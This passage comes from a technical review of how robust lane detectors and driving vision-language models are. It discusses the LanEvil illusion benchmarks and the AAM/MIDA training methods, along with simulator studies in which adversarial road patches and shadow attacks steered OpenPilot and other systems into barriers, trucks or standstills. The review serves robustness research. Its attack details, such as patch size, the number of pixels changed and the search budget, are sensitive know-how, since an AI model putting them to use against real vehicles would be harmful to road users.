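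Physical limits are therefore a good reason to restrict the patches in an adaptive test, but the test is still needed. The reply is more convincing for attackers who can only print a pattern they found online. Against them, a defence that stops old patches is useful until somebody publishes a new patch.

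## Benchmarks of natural road-surface illusions and training against them

Researchers can test a lane detector against shadows, tyre marks and reflections without an adaptive attacker. But to measure the effect of a shadow, for example, they need two images of the same road that differ only in the shadow, and ordinary driving footage almost never contains such pairs.

### Fainter lines and false lines

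Most robustness tests for driving models change the whole image. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives some typical recipes. Fog mixes each pixel of the image $I$ with a smooth random pattern $M$, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha\cdot 255\cdot M.$$

The fog's opacity $\alpha$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so where $M$ hardly varies, only 20 to 60% of the contrast between paint and asphalt remains. Motion blur averages each pixel with its horizontal neighbours over a width of 15 to 34 pixels. A 30-pixel blur reduces the contrast of a vertical lane line 10 pixels wide to a third. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that motion blur caused a significant drop in performance even though it barely changed the overall distribution of pixel values.

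Fog and blur make the real lane lines fainter. A tyre mark leaves the paint at full contrast but adds another long, thin shape beside it, which the detector may report as a line. The same recipes render glare as a bright round spot, which can hide a line but doesn't look like one.

Detecting a false lane line lowers F1 but not accuracy, as long as the detector still finds the real lines. F1 is therefore the more useful image-based metric for road marks that look like lane paint.

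### Changing one thing in a scene

*LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) renders both images in the CARLA simulator because matched photographs are scarce. The same group, led from Beihang University, published an extended version, *LanEvil++*, in July 2026, which adds video clips and questions for vision-language models. For lane detectors, both versions have 94 editable 3D scenes, 40,000 training images without designed illusions, and 50,292 test images.

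Zhang and colleagues describe a scene as

$$\Phi = (\langle S, X\rangle, C),$$

where $S$ is the set of fixed objects, including the road surface, $X$ is the set of moving ones, and $C$ is the weather and light. The simulator turns $\Phi$ into a camera image. To create an illusion, the researchers change one of the three parts, keep the others as they were, and render the scene again. For a tyre mark, they alter the texture of one area of road and send the car along the same route as before. Any difference in the detector's score should then come from the mark.

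| Group | Types | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | The road surface, or an object beside it |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | Road users on a previously empty road |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, rails, wires | The brightness and angle of the light |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | Wet surfaces, light sources and shiny bodywork |

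Some of these closely resemble lane paint. Sunlight through the gaps in a railing casts bright stripes on the road, with much the same colour and shape as lane lines. The reflected streetlights are white or yellow, the two usual colours of road paint.

The effect of shadows is less completely isolated, because changing the sun's angle and brightness alters the whole road as well as the shadow. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from the lighting. Traffic obstruction isn't an illusion in the ordinary sense, since a parked van mostly hides a line.

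The 2026 paper justifies the 14 types with American and British crash records, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views as contributing factors. It also considers how often each effect appears in driving datasets and how often it made OpenPilot fail. This evidence is reassuring, but the types are the same as in 2024, so they may have been chosen before the analysis.

Each type has five levels of severity. Each basic case comes in an unaltered version and up to ten altered ones, and each version is a run of 50 to 300 consecutive frames, so the 50,292 test images amount to far fewer independent examples. Two groups of annotators labelled every image and a third reviewed the averaged result. Readers can download LanEvil's training and test sets, with TuSimple-style labels, from its *Detailed explanation of the dataset*, but have to request the 2026 paper's data by email.

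### What seven detectors lost

Zhang and colleagues trained seven detectors from scratch on the 40,000 clean images. Five had appeared in the 2024 paper, and the 2026 paper reprints their scores unchanged. One of the five, BezierLaneNet, fits Bézier curves to lanes. The 2026 paper adds CLRNet and LaneFormer, which it describes as anchor-based models with transformer-style reasoning about the whole scene. SCNN used a VGG-16 backbone, and the others used ResNet-18.

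The first table gives the points of accuracy that each model lost when the illusions appeared.

| Model (family) | Accuracy without illusions | Road damage | Traffic obstruction | Shadow | Reflection | Published average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (segmentation) | 69.36% | 0.84 | 2.50 | 4.95 | 4.16 | 4.05 |
| UltraFast (row-wise) | 69.90% | 2.57 | 1.94 | 6.27 | 6.42 | 4.44 |
| BezierLaneNet (curve-fitting) | 75.52% | 2.62 | 3.07 | 9.54 | 5.87 | 5.52 |
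| GANet (keypoint) | 88.08% | 4.01 | 4.22 | 9.58 | 10.02 | 7.53 |
| LaneATT (anchor) | 78.85% | 2.43 | 2.66 | 6.59 | 7.59 | 5.32 |
| CLRNet (anchor) | 88.21% | 2.75 | 2.81 | 6.27 | 7.05 | 4.72 |
| LaneFormer (anchor) | 89.98% | 2.92 | 3.53 | 7.21 | 7.52 | 5.29 |
| Mean of seven | | 2.59 | 2.96 | 7.20 | 6.95 | 5.27 |

The second table gives the same losses in F1. The last column divides each model's average loss by its F1 without illusions.

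| Model | F1 without illusions | Road damage | Traffic obstruction | Shadow | Reflection | Published average loss | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 49.19% | 4.19 | 6.85 | 14.50 | 12.24 | 11.49 | 23% |
| UltraFast | 31.65% | 3.30 | 3.62 | 10.13 | 10.85 | 8.08 | 26% |
| BezierLaneNet | 47.95% | 2.85 | 7.49 | 9.52 | 8.81 | 8.46 | 18% |
| GANet | 83.25% | 5.15 | 10.45 | 15.83 | 17.78 | 14.61 | 18% |
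| LaneATT | 53.80% | 3.43 | 5.84 | 12.12 | 14.41 | 10.85 | 20% |
| CLRNet | 83.40% | 4.05 | 7.92 | 13.67 | 14.42 | 9.51 | 11% |
| LaneFormer | 86.11% | 4.45 | 8.26 | 13.80 | 15.19 | 10.43 | 12% |
| Mean of seven | | 3.92 | 7.20 | 12.80 | 13.39 | 10.49 | |

The headline losses of 5.27% in accuracy and 10.49% in F1 are differences in percentage points. Using absolute rather than relative losses makes a large difference to how the models rank. GANet loses the most points on both scores, as Zhang and colleagues highlight, but it started high, and UltraFast loses a larger share of its initial performance. Under illusions, GANet still reaches 80.55% accuracy, which is higher than LaneATT's accuracy on clean roads.

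Shadows lower accuracy the most, but reflections lower F1 slightly more than shadows do, by 13.39 points compared with 12.80. Since the gap between the two groups is small on either score, the safer conclusion is that lighting effects do much more harm than damaged roads.

The published averages weight the four groups equally for CLRNet and LaneFormer, but give more weight to groups with more images for the five older models. Nearly half of the altered images show reflections. With equal weights throughout, the mean losses are 4.93 points of accuracy and 9.33 of F1. CLRNet's F1 without illusions also looks like a misprint, because its four group scores average 83.90, not 83.40. Its average loss would then be 10.0 points. Neither correction changes the overall pattern, but equal weighting lowers LaneATT's accuracy loss to 4.82 points, so the two newer anchor-based models have no clear advantage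 over it in points lost, although they start from a much better score.

These results give little reason to prefer one model family over another. Only the anchor-based family has more than one model, and the curve-fitting model, BezierLaneNet, loses almost as much accuracy to shadows as GANet does. Zhang and colleagues also report that deeper backbones tended to improve both ordinary performance and robustness, which makes it harder to attribute differences in robustness to how a model represents lane lines.

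### Mild illusions, severe ones and real photographs

Severity matters much more than the choice of detector. On average, the mildest images lower accuracy by 2.51 points and F1 by 6.94, while the most severe (level 5) lower them by 19.07 and 33.89. If the F1 drop grows with each level, level-5 images can make up at most about 13% of the altered images, because a larger share would push the average F1 drop above 10.49. The overall averages therefore mostly reflect mild illusions.

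In a pilot with 100 images per combination, pairs of illusions lowered GANet's accuracy by 8.3 to 9.4 points, only slightly more than the average of about 7.5 points for single illusions. The comparison is rough because the pilot used different scenes from the main test set. On the main set, shadows alone lowered GANet's accuracy by 9.58 points, more than any pair did in the pilot.

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues also ran tests on 1,400 real photographs covering all 14 types, taken from a car that drove the same routes in different weather and at different times of day. A LaneATT model trained on TuSimple lost 7.48 points of accuracy to road damage, 8.61 to traffic obstruction, 12.84 to reflections and 13.55 to shadows. These losses are roughly two to three times those in the simulated version, and the illusions rank in much the same order. The larger losses can't be attributed to the real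 illusions alone, because the clean photographs were taken at other times and so differed in other ways too, and because the model had trained on clear highway scenes. Still, the simulator does not seem to exaggerate the problem.

Transferring models between LanEvil and CULane gives some idea of how closely LanEvil's rendered roads resemble real ones. Fine-tuning the LanEvil-trained LaneATT on just 100 CULane photographs raised its F1 on CULane to 73.98%, which closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to a model trained on CULane. A CULane-trained model scored 55.98% on LanEvil's test set and 68.41% after fine-tuning on LanEvil's clean training images, while its score on CULane fell by only 0.54 points. Those training images contain no designed illusions, so much of the 12-point gain must come from adapting to rendered roads.

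### Smaller losses for vision-language models

The 2026 version also tests four vision-language models for driving, which give written answers to questions about a scene. To test them, LanEvil++ includes 1,596 six-frame clips, 465 of them without illusions, and 41,855 question-and-answer pairs. GPT-4o wrote the questions from templates, and human experts corrected them. The questions cover six tasks, from describing the scene to choosing an action.

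The main measure is the GPT score, ChatGPT's grade of how closely an answer matches the expected one. The table shows the points lost in each group.

| Model | Road damage | Traffic obstruction | Shadow | Reflection | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 1.16 | 4.24 | 0.51 | 3.41 | 2.38 |
| Dolphins | 1.29 | 1.49 | 0.34 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Omni-L | 1.11 | 3.89 | 0.78 | 3.26 | 2.26 |
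| Omni-Q | 1.08 | 3.42 | 0.61 | 3.35 | 2.11 |

The mean loss is 2.03 points, and a second score, for wording quality, falls by 0.75. Shadows, which hurt lane detectors so much, cause a loss of only 0.56 points. Traffic obstruction causes the largest loss, 3.51 points according to the text, although the four models in the table average 3.26. At the highest severity, the mean loss reaches 9.11 points.

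A less demanding test is a likelier explanation for this result than language models being robust to shadows. A model can describe the weather or recognise a cyclist correctly without locating the lane line to within 20 pixels, so an error of that size might not change its answer. Adding cars and pedestrians, however, changes what the model has to describe.

Zhang and colleagues say that they tuned the models on LanEvil++, but also that it provides only a test set for such models. If they tuned and tested on related clips, the reported drops in score may be too small. Dolphins, which they call the most robust, also had by far the lowest starting score, about 65 compared with 83 to 86 for the others.

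### Attention Area Mixing, step by step

Along with the first benchmark, the group proposed a training method called Attention Area Mixing (AAM). It finds areas in a detector's training images that distract the detector and pastes them into other images.

The developer first picks out the hard examples, images where the detector's accuracy or F1 is below the dataset's average. For each one, the software uses the gradients of the detector's error to compute an attention map, a heat map of the image areas that most influenced the detector. It then blurs the map slightly, keeps the areas above a threshold and discards the very small ones.

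It then compares each remaining area $r$ with the true lane lines $G$. Areas with too little overlap are places where the detector was looking at something other than a line. Their bounding boxes go into a collection,

$$R = \{\,\text{box}(r) : \text{overlap}(r, G) < \theta\,\},$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest acceptable overlap. Suppose the detector paid close attention to a kerb two metres from the nearest line. The method cuts out that piece of kerb. It then blends a randomly chosen box from the collection into each training image, at a position that depends on where the true lines are. The labels stay the same, so the detector has to learn that the pasted piece is not a line.

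Like adversarial training, this method concentrates on a model's own mistakes. But it takes the pasted pieces from existing photographs or renderings instead of optimising them, so it can only collect distractions that appear in those images.

AAM++, the 2026 version, adds pieces that the detector ignored. On an attention map scaled from 0 to 1, high-attention areas score above 0.6 and low-attention areas score 0.4 or below. The software pastes high-attention pieces where attention is usually low, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues want this to reduce the detector's bias towards particular places.

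The selection rule is odd for the ignored pieces, though. The paper selects both kinds of piece by their low overlap with the true lane lines. Low overlap indicates a mistake if the detector attended to the piece, but if the detector ignored it, the piece is just background that it was right to ignore. As printed, the rule would collect this harmless background and leave out the missed lane lines, which have high overlap and are the mistakes worth learning from. The code may well use a more sensible rule than the printed formula.

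Vision-language models get a further treatment, Prompt Adversarial Tuning++ (PAT++). It leaves the model's parameters alone and searches for a short text, $\tilde t$, to put in front of every question. The original PAT protected language models from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety rules. PAT++ minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(\tilde t) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}(\tilde t),$$

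with $\alpha$ set to 0.6. On ordinary clips, the loss is low when the model still gives the right answer. On hard clips, it is low when the model produces the sentence "I will focus on the factors affecting the road". The hard term does not reward a correct answer, so it relies on the model doing better once it has promised to concentrate.

Together the two methods form the Multimodal Illusion Defense Approach (MIDA). For a lane detector, which takes no text, MIDA is just AAM++.

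### How much the training helped

On LaneATT and UltraFast, AAM raised accuracy under illusions by an average of 3.76% and AAM++ by 4.23% (probably percentage points, like the losses). Zhang and colleagues compared AAM and AAM++ with five established methods: cutout, which blanks out a square; copy-paste, which moves objects from one image to another; random colour shifts; MixUp, which blends two whole images; and adversarial training with projected gradient descent. These methods typically gained less than 1.5%, and 1.24% on average.

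That average seems to leave out adversarial training, which in the 2024 results made the detectors 1.45% worse than no defence. If the other four methods gained 1.5% each, including it would lower the average to about 0.9%. The 2026 paper repeats the 1.24% but no longer mentions the decline.

LaneATT and UltraFast lost about 4.9 points on average, so a gain of 4.23 would undo most of the damage if their accuracy on clean images did not change. If the training also raised clean accuracy by four points, the detectors would be better in general, but the illusions would still lower their accuracy by nearly as much as before. Zhang and colleagues do not report clean accuracy before and after the training, so it is unclear how much the training protects against the illusions or how it affects accuracy in normal driving.

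The results for vision-language models suggest that much of MIDA's benefit comes from general improvement. MIDA raised the GPT score of DriveLM and Dolphins by 3.82% on average, compared with 1.93% for the other methods. But illusions had lowered DriveLM's score by only 2.38 points and Dolphins' by 1.39. Cancelling the effect of the illusions could not gain more than that, so MIDA must also have improved the answers in some other way, perhaps by getting the models used to the style of the questions.

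A separate test of settings adds to the doubt. DriveLM with PAT++ scored at most 80.93 in this test, while the undefended model scored 80.91 under illusions in the main results. LaneATT with AAM++ reached nearly 90% accuracy, 11 points higher than the undefended model on clean scenes. Unless the settings test used different images or models, PAT++ appears to barely help DriveLM, and the gain for LaneATT looks implausibly large.

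Zhang and colleagues also tested MIDA on weather, blur, noise, compression and sensor faults. LaneATT's accuracy stayed between 74% and 88%. For several of these conditions, including snow and Gaussian blur, it was 1 to 2 points higher than with the other methods. The advantage is modest, but it suggests that AAM++ taught the detector more than how to ignore the particular pieces it was trained on.

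### Training on weather, noise and sensor faults

Other recent work mostly covers whole-image effects. CULane has test images with shadows and dazzling light, but each category shows different roads, so a low score in shadow could be due to the road or the traffic rather than the shadow. *SnowyLane* (2025) points out that TuSimple and CULane lack adverse weather, and that the datasets with snow have only a few images of it falling and none of covered roads. Because the paint on a covered road isn't visible, *SnowyLane* uses roadside infrastructure to infer where the lane is.

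*HG-Lane* (2026) generates snow, rain, fog, night and dusk versions of existing good-weather lane scenes. It keeps the lane lines in place, so the original labels still apply. The benchmark has 30,000 images in six categories, including normal scenes. With the generated images, CLRNet's F1 rose by 38.8% in snow, 26.84% in fog, 21.5% at night, 14.96% in rain and 12.04% at dusk.

Its F1 in normal scenes also rose, by 8.63%. This is the clearest result on clean images in this group of studies, and it suggests a benefit where adversarial training often reduces performance. The weather images come from the same generator as those in the benchmark, which probably inflates the larger gains, although *HG-Lane* reports tests on real datasets as well. The paper also acknowledges that a detector may learn the lines' usual positions instead of detecting them, because the generator preserves the labels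 and so never moves the lines.

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) tests steering networks on images altered at five intensities. In one simulator, Gaussian noise cut the lane-keeping success rate from 100% to 86%. Jitter in the successful runs rose from 2.83% to 44.8%, so counting only failures would have missed most of the effect. A small model car did better, with 98% success and 9.4% jitter.

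Training a model on a corruption tends to make it more robust to that corruption. *DV-3DLane* (2024) locates lane lines in 3D and relies on precise calibration of its sensors' positions and angles. Adding calibration errors during training made the detector much less sensitive to them, and larger errors helped more than small ones. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) found that standard augmentation also made models that draw road maps more robust to camera and LiDAR faults. It cautions that no list of corruptions can cover everything a car will encounter.

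### Does any of this help against a patch?

Nobody appears to have trained a lane detector on natural illusions and then optimised a road patch against it. MIDA's tests beyond illusions include snow and compression but no patches. The evidence on whether AAM++ protects against a DRP attack is only indirect.

The white-box patches of Sato and Chen reduced SCNN's image accuracy by 31 points, LaneATT's by 43 and UltraFast's by 51. Under natural illusions, SCNN again lost the least accuracy, but LaneATT lost more than UltraFast, and SCNN's F1 score fell the most. Three models with such inconsistent rankings cannot show that robustness to patches and robustness to natural illusions are correlated. The sizes of the losses are more informative than the rankings, even allowing for the different datasets. Optimised patches reduced these models' accuracy by roughly eight to eleven times as much as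 the average illusion did, and by more than the most severe illusions did on average.

On LanEvil, adversarial training against the worst small change to every pixel made detectors slightly worse at handling shadows and tyre marks. Lechner and colleagues similarly found that adversarially trained steering networks did worse in autumn and at night. These results do not settle whether training on natural illusions protects against adversarial pixel changes, but they make it less plausible that it does so automatically.

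A simple model shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a detector places a lane line by adding up the brightness of $n$ spots on the road, with weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ that are positive and add up to 1. Natural dirt changes each spot independently by a typical amount $\varepsilon$. An attacker can change each by up to $\varepsilon$ and chooses the direction. The resulting errors are

$$\text{natural: } \varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \text{attacked: } \varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|.$$

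If the detector relies on one spot, the natural and adversarial errors both equal $\varepsilon$. Training on naturally dirty roads would encourage it to rely on many spots, because independent changes to them tend to cancel. With 100 spots of equal weight, the natural error falls to $0.1\varepsilon$, but an attacker can still cause an error of $\varepsilon$ by brightening all 100. The detector's error on a natural benchmark would therefore fall tenfold, even though the detector would be as easy to attack as before.

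The model treats shadows as independent specks and the detector as a weighted sum, which real ones are not, but it does show why averages can mislead. Natural training optimizes a detector for common conditions, while an attacker searches for rare patterns that fool it. Suppose one dirt-like pattern in 10,000 fools a detector. A test with 1,000 random patterns has about a 90% chance of including none of these. The black-box attack of Sato and Chen tries 20,000 altered versions of a patch, which would include two such patterns on average even if they were chosen at random.

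Training on illusions is more likely to help when the attacker has few choices. A drawn white line, or a strip of light in the shadow attack, can vary in only a few ways, so a training set could cover most of the possibilities. LanEvil's railing shadows look a lot like those strips. A DRP pattern has thousands of adjustable pixels, and no collection of tyre marks and road repairs will come close to covering the patterns they can form.

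## Closed-loop tests in driving simulators

LanEvil measures how much detectors' performance drops on individual images, which doesn't show whether a shadow or tyre mark would make a car leave its lane. Researchers can test this by letting the detector steer a car in a driving simulator.

### What a simulator adds to a replay

Unlike a replay, a simulator draws every frame from a 3D model of the road, so the car can start from any position, drive anywhere and hit other objects. A physics engine calculates how the tyres grip and what happens on impact.

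Simulator tests do not use a real road or a real camera. Rendered asphalt is usually cleaner and more uniform than the worn surface of real roads. For the DRP runs, Sato and colleagues modified OpenPilot to take frames from the simulator instead of its camera driver, so lens blur, sensor noise and automatic exposure could affect the detector only to the extent that the simulator reproduced them.

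The simulator was also too slow to run OpenPilot in real time. Sato and colleagues switched off its timer and, after each frame, ran five control steps that each covered 10 milliseconds of simulated driving. This preserved the limit on how fast the steering can turn, but the software never received a late frame.

### Into a barrier and a truck

Sato and colleagues ran OpenPilot v0.6.6 with the parameters of a Toyota RAV4 in LGSVL, an open-source simulator built on the Unity game engine. OpenPilot steered, while a PID controller held the speed steady. The patch was 5.4 metres wide and 70 metres long, about twice the length of the patches in the main replay trials.

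The tests used one highway scene with a concrete barrier to the left of the lane and one local-road scene with an oncoming truck. In each scene, the car made ten runs from each of 18 starting positions, which combined two distances from the patch (50 and 100 metres) with nine sideways offsets spanning nearly the full width of the lane.

| | Highway | Local road |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 2.7 m |
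| Speed | 65 mph (105 km/h) | 45 mph (72 km/h) |
| Attacker's goal | Hit the barrier | Hit the truck |
| Average largest deviation | 0.76 m | 0.55 m |
| Average time to success | 0.97 s | 1.36 s |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 100% |

The car first steered towards the lane centre to correct its starting offset, then veered left as the patch took effect. On the highway it bounced off the barrier, and on the local road the crash stopped both vehicles. Without the patch, the car strayed less than 2 centimetres on average, so OpenPilot's ordinary errors cannot explain the crashes.

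The number of runs is uncertain because eighteen starts with ten repeats each make 180 runs per scene, but the results table lists 100 successes out of 100. Sato and colleagues report no failed attacks. The highway deviations had a standard deviation of only 5 millimetres, so the repeats added little new information. The 80 replay scenarios are stronger evidence of how widely the attack works than a hundred nearly identical crashes on one simulated road.

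The simulator runs suggest that the attack does not depend on distortions in replayed frames, because the patch also worked on views rendered from the car's actual position. It also worked against v0.6.6, the version that had resisted 10% of attacks in replay, though the longer patch may have helped.

The crashes depended on where the obstacles stood. A deviation of 0.76 metres takes the car only about 2.5 centimetres over the highway line, so the barrier must have stood right beside the lane. Without the barrier, the car might have recovered. In *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) ran the DRP attack in the same simulator. The car drifted more than a metre, entered the opposite lane and returned to its own after passing the patch.

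The car left its lane when the attacker could change 50% or 30% of the patch's pixels. At 10%, it stayed in its lane but drove less steadily. These runs were preliminary, so the exact point at which the attack stops working may differ on another road.

Liang and colleagues then traced the error through OpenPilot. As the car approached the patch, the network's confidence in both lane lines dropped sharply before the car deviated. OpenPilot then relied more on the path the network predicts directly, but the patch had bent that path to the left as well. The fallback gave little protection because both outputs came from the same network and the same image.

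LGSVL did not simulate emergency braking, collision warnings or the driver. A 100% collision rate in these runs therefore applies to a car without a driver or these safety features. Sato and colleagues used a real vehicle to test some of the missing safety features.

### Steering off the road, or stopping on it

Blazevic and colleagues tested SCNN, RESA, ERFNet and ResNet-50 in MetaDrive, a simulator that can generate an unlimited number of roads. They used 100 scenarios for each of two attacks, with a target speed of 100 km/h.

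The networks' outputs passed through a simple steering system. The software converted the detected lines to a bird's-eye view, fitted a curve to each and found the midpoint between the two nearest lines at the bottom of the image. A PID controller then received a left or right correction, depending on which side of the image centre the midpoint fell. The correction was the same size however large the error, and the shape of the road further ahead had little effect on it, whereas OpenPilot's controller follows a path that extends well ahead of the car. If the software found no lane lines, the car braked.

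In the first attack, the researchers pasted the patch into the camera stream, where it stayed at the bottom of every image until the run ended. A real attacker would need control of the camera feed to do this. In the second attack, they placed a white rectangle on the simulated road and replaced it with the patch in each camera image. The patch therefore grew and moved in the image as the car approached, but this method probably left out the effects of light and shade.

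An attack succeeded if the car left the road, or if the software mostly failed to find two lane lines during the last 20 simulation steps (0.4 seconds). The table gives the success rates and the average E2E-LD, the car's largest distance from the lane centre.

| Model | Success, camera stream | E2E-LD without and with attack | Success, rendered on road | E2E-LD without and with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
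| ResNet-50 | 94.74% | 0.16 m, 0.07 m* | 98.33% | 0.20 m, 0.00 m* |
| RESA | 100% | 0.10 m, 0.40 m | 66.66% | 0.22 m, 1.64 m |
| SCNN | 100% | 0.00 m, 0.00 m* | 47.50% | 0.01 m, 0.06 m* |
| ERFNet | 98.96% | 0.07 m, 0.26 m | 20.69% | 0.05 m, 2.71 m |

\* Every successful attack ended with the car at a standstill.

ResNet-50 has the highest attack success rate under rendered patches but no measurable deviation. The patch made the model stop detecting lane lines while the car was still near the middle of the lane, so the car braked and stopped there. E2E-LD measures only sideways distance, so stopping does not increase it. With the patch in the camera stream, the attack appeared to improve ResNet-50's lane-keeping because the car stopped before drifting as far as it normally did.

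ERFNet resisted most rendered patches, but its average deviation under attack was 2.71 metres. It ranks best by attack success rate, while ResNet-50 ranks best by E2E-LD despite stopping in the road in nearly every attacked run. Stopping in a motorway lane can also cause a serious crash, so cars that steered away and cars that stopped need to be counted separately.

Blazevic and colleagues say that the attack steered RESA and ERFNet off the road. This claim fits the results for rendered patches better than those for the camera stream. Camera-stream attacks on ERFNet succeeded 99% of the time, but the average deviation was 0.26 metres, which is too small for most of those cars to have left the road. Lost lane lines probably also account for many of those successes.

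The rule that the car must brake also affects how long the attack lasts. A car that keeps its speed soon passes a short patch, but a braking car has the patch in view for longer, and indefinitely if it stops with the patch still ahead. A system that held its last good steering command for half a second might have passed some of these patches safely. The success rates depend on the braking rule as well as on the networks.

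### The runs that failed without a patch

Because the four CULane-trained networks often misread MetaDrive's lanes, Blazevic and colleagues first ran every scenario without an attack and counted only those that the car completed. Runs lasted up to 10 seconds with the rendered patch and up to 8 seconds with the camera-stream attack, and longer runs gave the networks more chances to fail.

With at most 100 scenarios, ResNet-50's 98.33% can only mean 59 successes out of 60, so 40 scenarios were excluded because the car failed them with no patch on the road. SCNN's 47.50% must come from 40 or 80 scenarios, and ERFNet's 20.69% from 29, 58 or 87. Each network was therefore tested on a different set of roads, those it could already handle without a patch, and some of the difference between the networks may come from the roads.

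This makes the simulator a doubtful substitute for real driving. A network that cannot reliably detect lanes in unperturbed MetaDrive images may miss them entirely after only a slight disturbance.

However, the rendered attack was far from the strongest possible. Blazevic and colleagues optimised each patch for one camera frame, and they say this is why rendered patches generally worked less well than a patch fixed in the image. The listed patch size is 1 by 1, presumably in metres, while a DRP patch covers hundreds of square metres. Blazevic and colleagues suspect that ERFNet depends more than the other models on where the patch appears in the image, which would explain its fall from 99% to 21%. A patch optimised over the whole approach might remove much of that advantage.

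ResNet-50's small rise, from 95% to 98%, goes against the general pattern. The researchers attribute it to different random seeds, which would have produced different roads, but their configuration table lists the same seed for both attacks. The different sets of completed scenarios are a more likely cause.

### Natural illusions in CARLA

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenPilot in eight LanEvil scenes in the CARLA simulator, two from each group of illusions. They ran each case five times, starting the car 5 to 10 metres before the illusion with a speed limit of 45 mph. They counted a run as a failure if the car deviated by more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds, the DRP limit for local roads.

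In the road-damage scenes, OpenPilot went past that limit in 92.31% of frames. In one tyre-mark scene it drove into a wall. This percentage is hard to interpret because the paper gives no matching figure for the clean scenes. It also doesn't show how many drives went past the limit, since a single long departure would fill many frames.

When the group first published these OpenPilot runs in 2024, it also tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo responded to false lane lines by stopping, so the researchers counted stops instead of deviations. A car that stopped in the middle of its lane would have passed under the OpenPilot criterion. Apollo stopped in six of eight cases.

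The 2026 paper replaces Apollo with LMDrive, a vision-language model that drives the car itself. LMDrive failed in 77.5% of runs with illusions and 11.25% of runs without them. This is the clearest result of the group because it compares the same system with and without the illusions. In one scene, the shadow of a railing led the car to crash at the roadside.

It is unclear how many runs the clean rate of 11.25% is based on. Eight cases with five repeats make 40 runs, and 77.5% of 40 is 31, but 11.25% of 40 is 4.5. There may have been 80 clean runs, or the rate may be an average of something other than whole runs. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the two rates differ by 66 points, but eight scenes are a small sample even with repeated runs.

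The limit on deviation may exaggerate some failures. It was meant for a Toyota RAV4 on a narrow local road, but Zhang and colleagues drove an Audi and used the same limit in every scene. On a wider road, a car could exceed it without touching a line. Two of the scenes contain traffic obstructions, such as pedestrians, bicycles or other vehicles. A car that moved 30 centimetres to the side to give a cyclist more room would count as deceived.

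Even so, LMDrive's failures suggest that question-and-answer scores underestimate the danger. The four vision-language models on the same benchmark lost only about 2 points on those scores, but LMDrive was not among them, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Shadow attacks and whole driving systems

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* describes a deliberate version of the railing shadow. The attacker uses an object on private land to shape the strips of light, which avoids the illegal road markings that other attacks need.

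The researchers tested the attack on OpenPilot in CARLA in three dangerous situations: a wrong left turn, a head-on collision and a departure from the road. The highest violation rate was 100%, which shows that the attack can work reliably in some conditions but not how often it would work in an arbitrary place.

Earlier CARLA attacks mostly targeted networks that map images directly to steering. *PCLA* (2025), which presents a framework for testing driving agents, summarises two of them. Boloor and colleagues painted lines pointing away from the intended turn at intersections and on bends, and cars hit walls or lost their way. Pavlitskaya and colleagues placed a patch at the roadside, and the car steered towards it and crashed. Neither attack had to fool a separate lane detector, so the results are weak evidence of how a modular system would have performed.

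Other parts of a driving system can sometimes cancel an attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), an adversarial example made a network predict a left turn, but the agent's GPS-based rules kept the car from turning. In a test of that network alone, the attack would have counted as a success. GPS rules would help less against a DRP patch, which moves a car by less than a metre, because ordinary satellite positioning is often no more precise than that.

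### Comparing the test designs

The published failure rates come from such different tests that they cannot rank the systems.

| Study | Driving system | Steering | Disturbance | Speed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | OpenPilot in LGSVL | Model predictive control | Dirt-like patch, 5.4 by 70 m | 45 or 65 mph | Hitting the barrier or truck |
| Blazevic and colleagues | Four segmentation networks in MetaDrive | PID with fixed corrections | Patch listed as 1 by 1 | 100 km/h target | Leaving the road or losing the lane lines |
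| Zhang and colleagues | OpenPilot in CARLA | OpenPilot's own | Eight scenes with natural illusions | Up to 45 mph | Over 0.285 m within 2.5 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | LMDrive in CARLA | LMDrive's own | Eight scenes with natural illusions | Not stated | Over 0.285 m within 2.5 s |

Success rates depend heavily on how each study defines success. If one study's 0.285-metre limit were applied to another's MetaDrive runs, ResNet-50's success rate would fall from 98% to about zero, because the cars stopped without drifting. If the barrier in the DRP highway scene had been half a metre further from the lane, the same patch and steering error might not have caused a collision by the time the researchers recorded a success.

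Reporting the whole drive would avoid some of this. *AD$^2$* (2026) attacks end-to-end driving systems in CARLA, tests a detector for such attacks, and measures the distance from the lane centre at every frame. Plotting those measurements alongside speed would show whether a car drifted, recovered or stopped, and readers could apply their own limit.

None of the studies in the table drove a car with a hardened lane detector. Zhang and colleagues developed MIDA to resist illusions, but they report no drives with it in their closed-loop section. Liang and colleagues proposed using the fall in confidence to trigger a defence, but left that for later work. The later cautious planner drove in simulation, but it leaves the detector unchanged. The abstract of *Securing the Lane* does not make clear whether its hardened networks steered a car.

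The missing experiment could be run in MetaDrive, an existing simulator that accepts different networks. Researchers could test an ordinary detector and a hardened one on the same simulated roads, with and without a patch, and optimise a new patch for each detector. Doing the same with LanEvil's scenes would show whether MIDA prevents crashes as well as detection errors. That comparison would need more than eight scenes, because with eight, preventing one failure would lower the failure rate by 12.5 percentage points.

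## Physical tests and production systems

Nobody appears to have driven a real car over an optimised patch on a marked road. The published tests each carry out only part of the attack physically, using printed paper and a real camera, a real car, stickers at a crossroads, or a small robot on a tabletop road.

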